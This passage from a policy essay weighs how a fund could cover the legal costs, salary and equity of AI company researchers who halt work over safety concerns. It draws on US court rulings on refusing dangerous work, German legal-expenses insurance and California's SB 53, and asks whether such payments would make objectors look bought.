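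Courts are the most authoritative judges of a refusal to work, and American courts have ruled on refusals of dangerous tasks. In 1974, two maintenance workers at a Whirlpool factory in Ohio refused to walk on a wire screen high above the floor, twelve days after a colleague had fallen through it and died. Their foreman sent them home without pay for the last six hours of their shift. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld the rule that let them refuse, which requires a reasonable belief that the work threatens death or serious injury. The Court added that the law does not require employers to pay workers who refuse.

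The standard can be stricter than this. Under federal labour law, workers who stop in good faith because of "abnormally dangerous conditions" at their workplace are not on strike. In a 1974 coal mining case, the Supreme Court ruled that the union needed objective evidence of the danger, not just a sincere belief. Both cases concerned dangers to the workers themselves, while an AI researcher would usually be worried about the public. A fund could still use these tests, but it could not wait for a judge to apply them each time. The Whirlpool case, which concerned six hours of work, took nearly six years to decide.

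A panel of, say, an AI evaluator, an employment lawyer and a former insider could decide in days. It would understand the technical question better than most judges, but it could not order the company to hand over documents. The engineer might also breach her confidentiality agreement by showing the panel documents she already has. Because the field is so small, she would have reason to ask whether any panel member held shares in her company or had friends there.

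Under many German legal expenses policies, if the insurer refuses to pay because it thinks a case is hopeless, the policyholder's own lawyer can write a reasoned opinion at the insurer's expense. That opinion binds the insurer unless it is obviously wrong. A fund for AI insiders could accept a similar opinion from a lawyer who had heard the facts under legal privilege, so the fund would never see the confidential evidence. The lawyer would have an interest in supporting the case, since the fund might then pay for more of their time, so the fund should probably use this method only for smaller sums.

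A fixed rule means nobody has to judge motives. The fund could pay whenever a company trained a model without a test that its own published policy required, or whenever at least five members of a team stopped work together. An engineer could then tell whether she was covered before she stopped. However, the company could avoid the first rule by rewriting its policy. *What if AI safety employees unionised* predicts that a company facing red lines would look for ways to cross them in substance while technically obeying them.

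The law is a poor source of fixed rules for a defence fund, partly because many whistleblower protections depend on a violation of the law, as AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) notes. California's SB 53 goes further by covering catastrophic risks, but only those that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a short list of causes. Gantt, a Harvard law student, thinks this definition would probably exclude a warning that a chatbot was contributing to users' psychotic episodes. A fund that copied it would probably also exclude an engineer who halted work on that chatbot.

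The best arrangement probably depends on how much money is at stake. The fund could pay legal costs within days on a lawyer's opinion, because a mistake would cost at most $200,000. A panel could approve salary payments month by month. Before paying for equity, the fund could wait for a settlement, a court ruling or a fixed condition that everyone could check. It could also pay first and judge the claim later, as companies do for directors, though an engineer who had spent a year's salary on rent could hardly repay it.

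### Money from the employer

Some of this protection would be much cheaper for an AI company to provide than for an outside fund. If ten researchers lost their jobs with $2 million in unvested shares each, an outside fund would need $20 million in cash to replace the shares. The company could let the shares keep vesting, which would take no cash and only the shares it had already promised. Many senior executives have "good reason" clauses that let them resign after, for example, a demotion and keep their severance pay and some unvested shares. A company could add halting work in good faith over safety to the list of reasons and extend the clause to its researchers.

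An escrowed legal budget is simpler still. The company would deposit money with an independent trustee, who would pay employees' lawyers without telling the company who had asked for help. A deposit of $2 million would cover ten people at $200,000 each. That is less than 0.4% of a year's revenue for any developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for some of SB 53's duties.

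A company that funds legal defence has to give up control of the money, because it could otherwise withdraw it under pressure. The accounting firm KPMG used to pay the legal costs of its partners and staff. In the mid-2000s, during a federal investigation into tax shelters it had sold, KPMG limited payments to $400,000 a person, made them conditional on cooperating with the government and stopped paying anyone whom prosecutors charged. A judge later dismissed the charges against thirteen defendants because prosecutors had pressed the firm to cut off their fees. An engineer in a dispute with an AI company would have no such remedy, because that ruling depended on the government's involvement.

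No AI company is publicly known to offer either version to ordinary staff, and companies have little reason to make halts easier. A recognised union could force an employer to negotiate over vesting but not to agree, and according to Astral Codex Ten, AI staff are unlikely to form one. Without a union, researchers could ask for these terms individually when companies are competing to hire them. Companies might agree to continued vesting only for people who had first taken their concern to a safety committee. That would give the company time to fix the problem, but also time to finish the training run.

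Outside funds can act without the employer's consent, which matters most when the company disputes the engineer's good faith, as OpenAI disputed the motives of the three researchers it fired in 2026. But the funds are too small to replace equity. A practical combination is for outside money to cover lawyers and a period of salary, and for contract terms to protect the shares.

### Whether cover would make objectors look bought

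A company could use any payment to discredit someone who halts work. Its lawyers could ask an engineer in front of a jury whether she knew, when she stopped work, that a group campaigning against AI would give her $2.6 million. Paid campaigners already face this kind of accusation. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* reports that Irreplaceable, a group planning student walkouts over AI, pays organisers $2,000 a week and does not disclose its donors. It also reports that a sceptic called the campaign astroturfing, or fake grassroots support. A halt fund with unnamed donors would invite the same charge.

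One reply to the charge of bribery is that cover only replaces what the engineer loses. Paying her legal fees doesn't make her richer, and few people think a striking car worker has been bribed by strike pay of $500 a week. Employers also use money to influence staff. An AI company's unvested shares reward those who stay and carry on, and before May 2024 OpenAI used vested equity to keep former staff quiet. A researcher who would lose $2 million by stopping, and so keeps training a model she thinks is dangerous, has a larger financial interest than one whose losses a fund has covered.

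This reply works well for legal costs and reasonably well for salary, provided that the fund deducts what the engineer earns elsewhere. It is weaker for equity. If the fund replaced all $2 million and she soon received new shares at another company, she would come out ahead. Full replacement might lead more people to halt work, but even if she only broke even, her halt would be weaker evidence of how worried she was. People took Kokotajlo seriously partly because he had been ready to lose most of his family's wealth, and a fully covered researcher could not show her sincerity in that way. Covering only half the equity would keep some of this evidence, because she would still lose $1 million.

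The fund could defend its members better if it published its payment formula and its donors before anyone made a claim, and never paid members more than they lost. Its payments also could not depend on what a member said in court, because American law forbids paying a witness for her testimony, although it allows payment for her expenses and lost time. A contract that paid an engineer for halting work could be legal under this rule, but one that paid her more if she testified against her employer could expose both her and the fund to prosecution.
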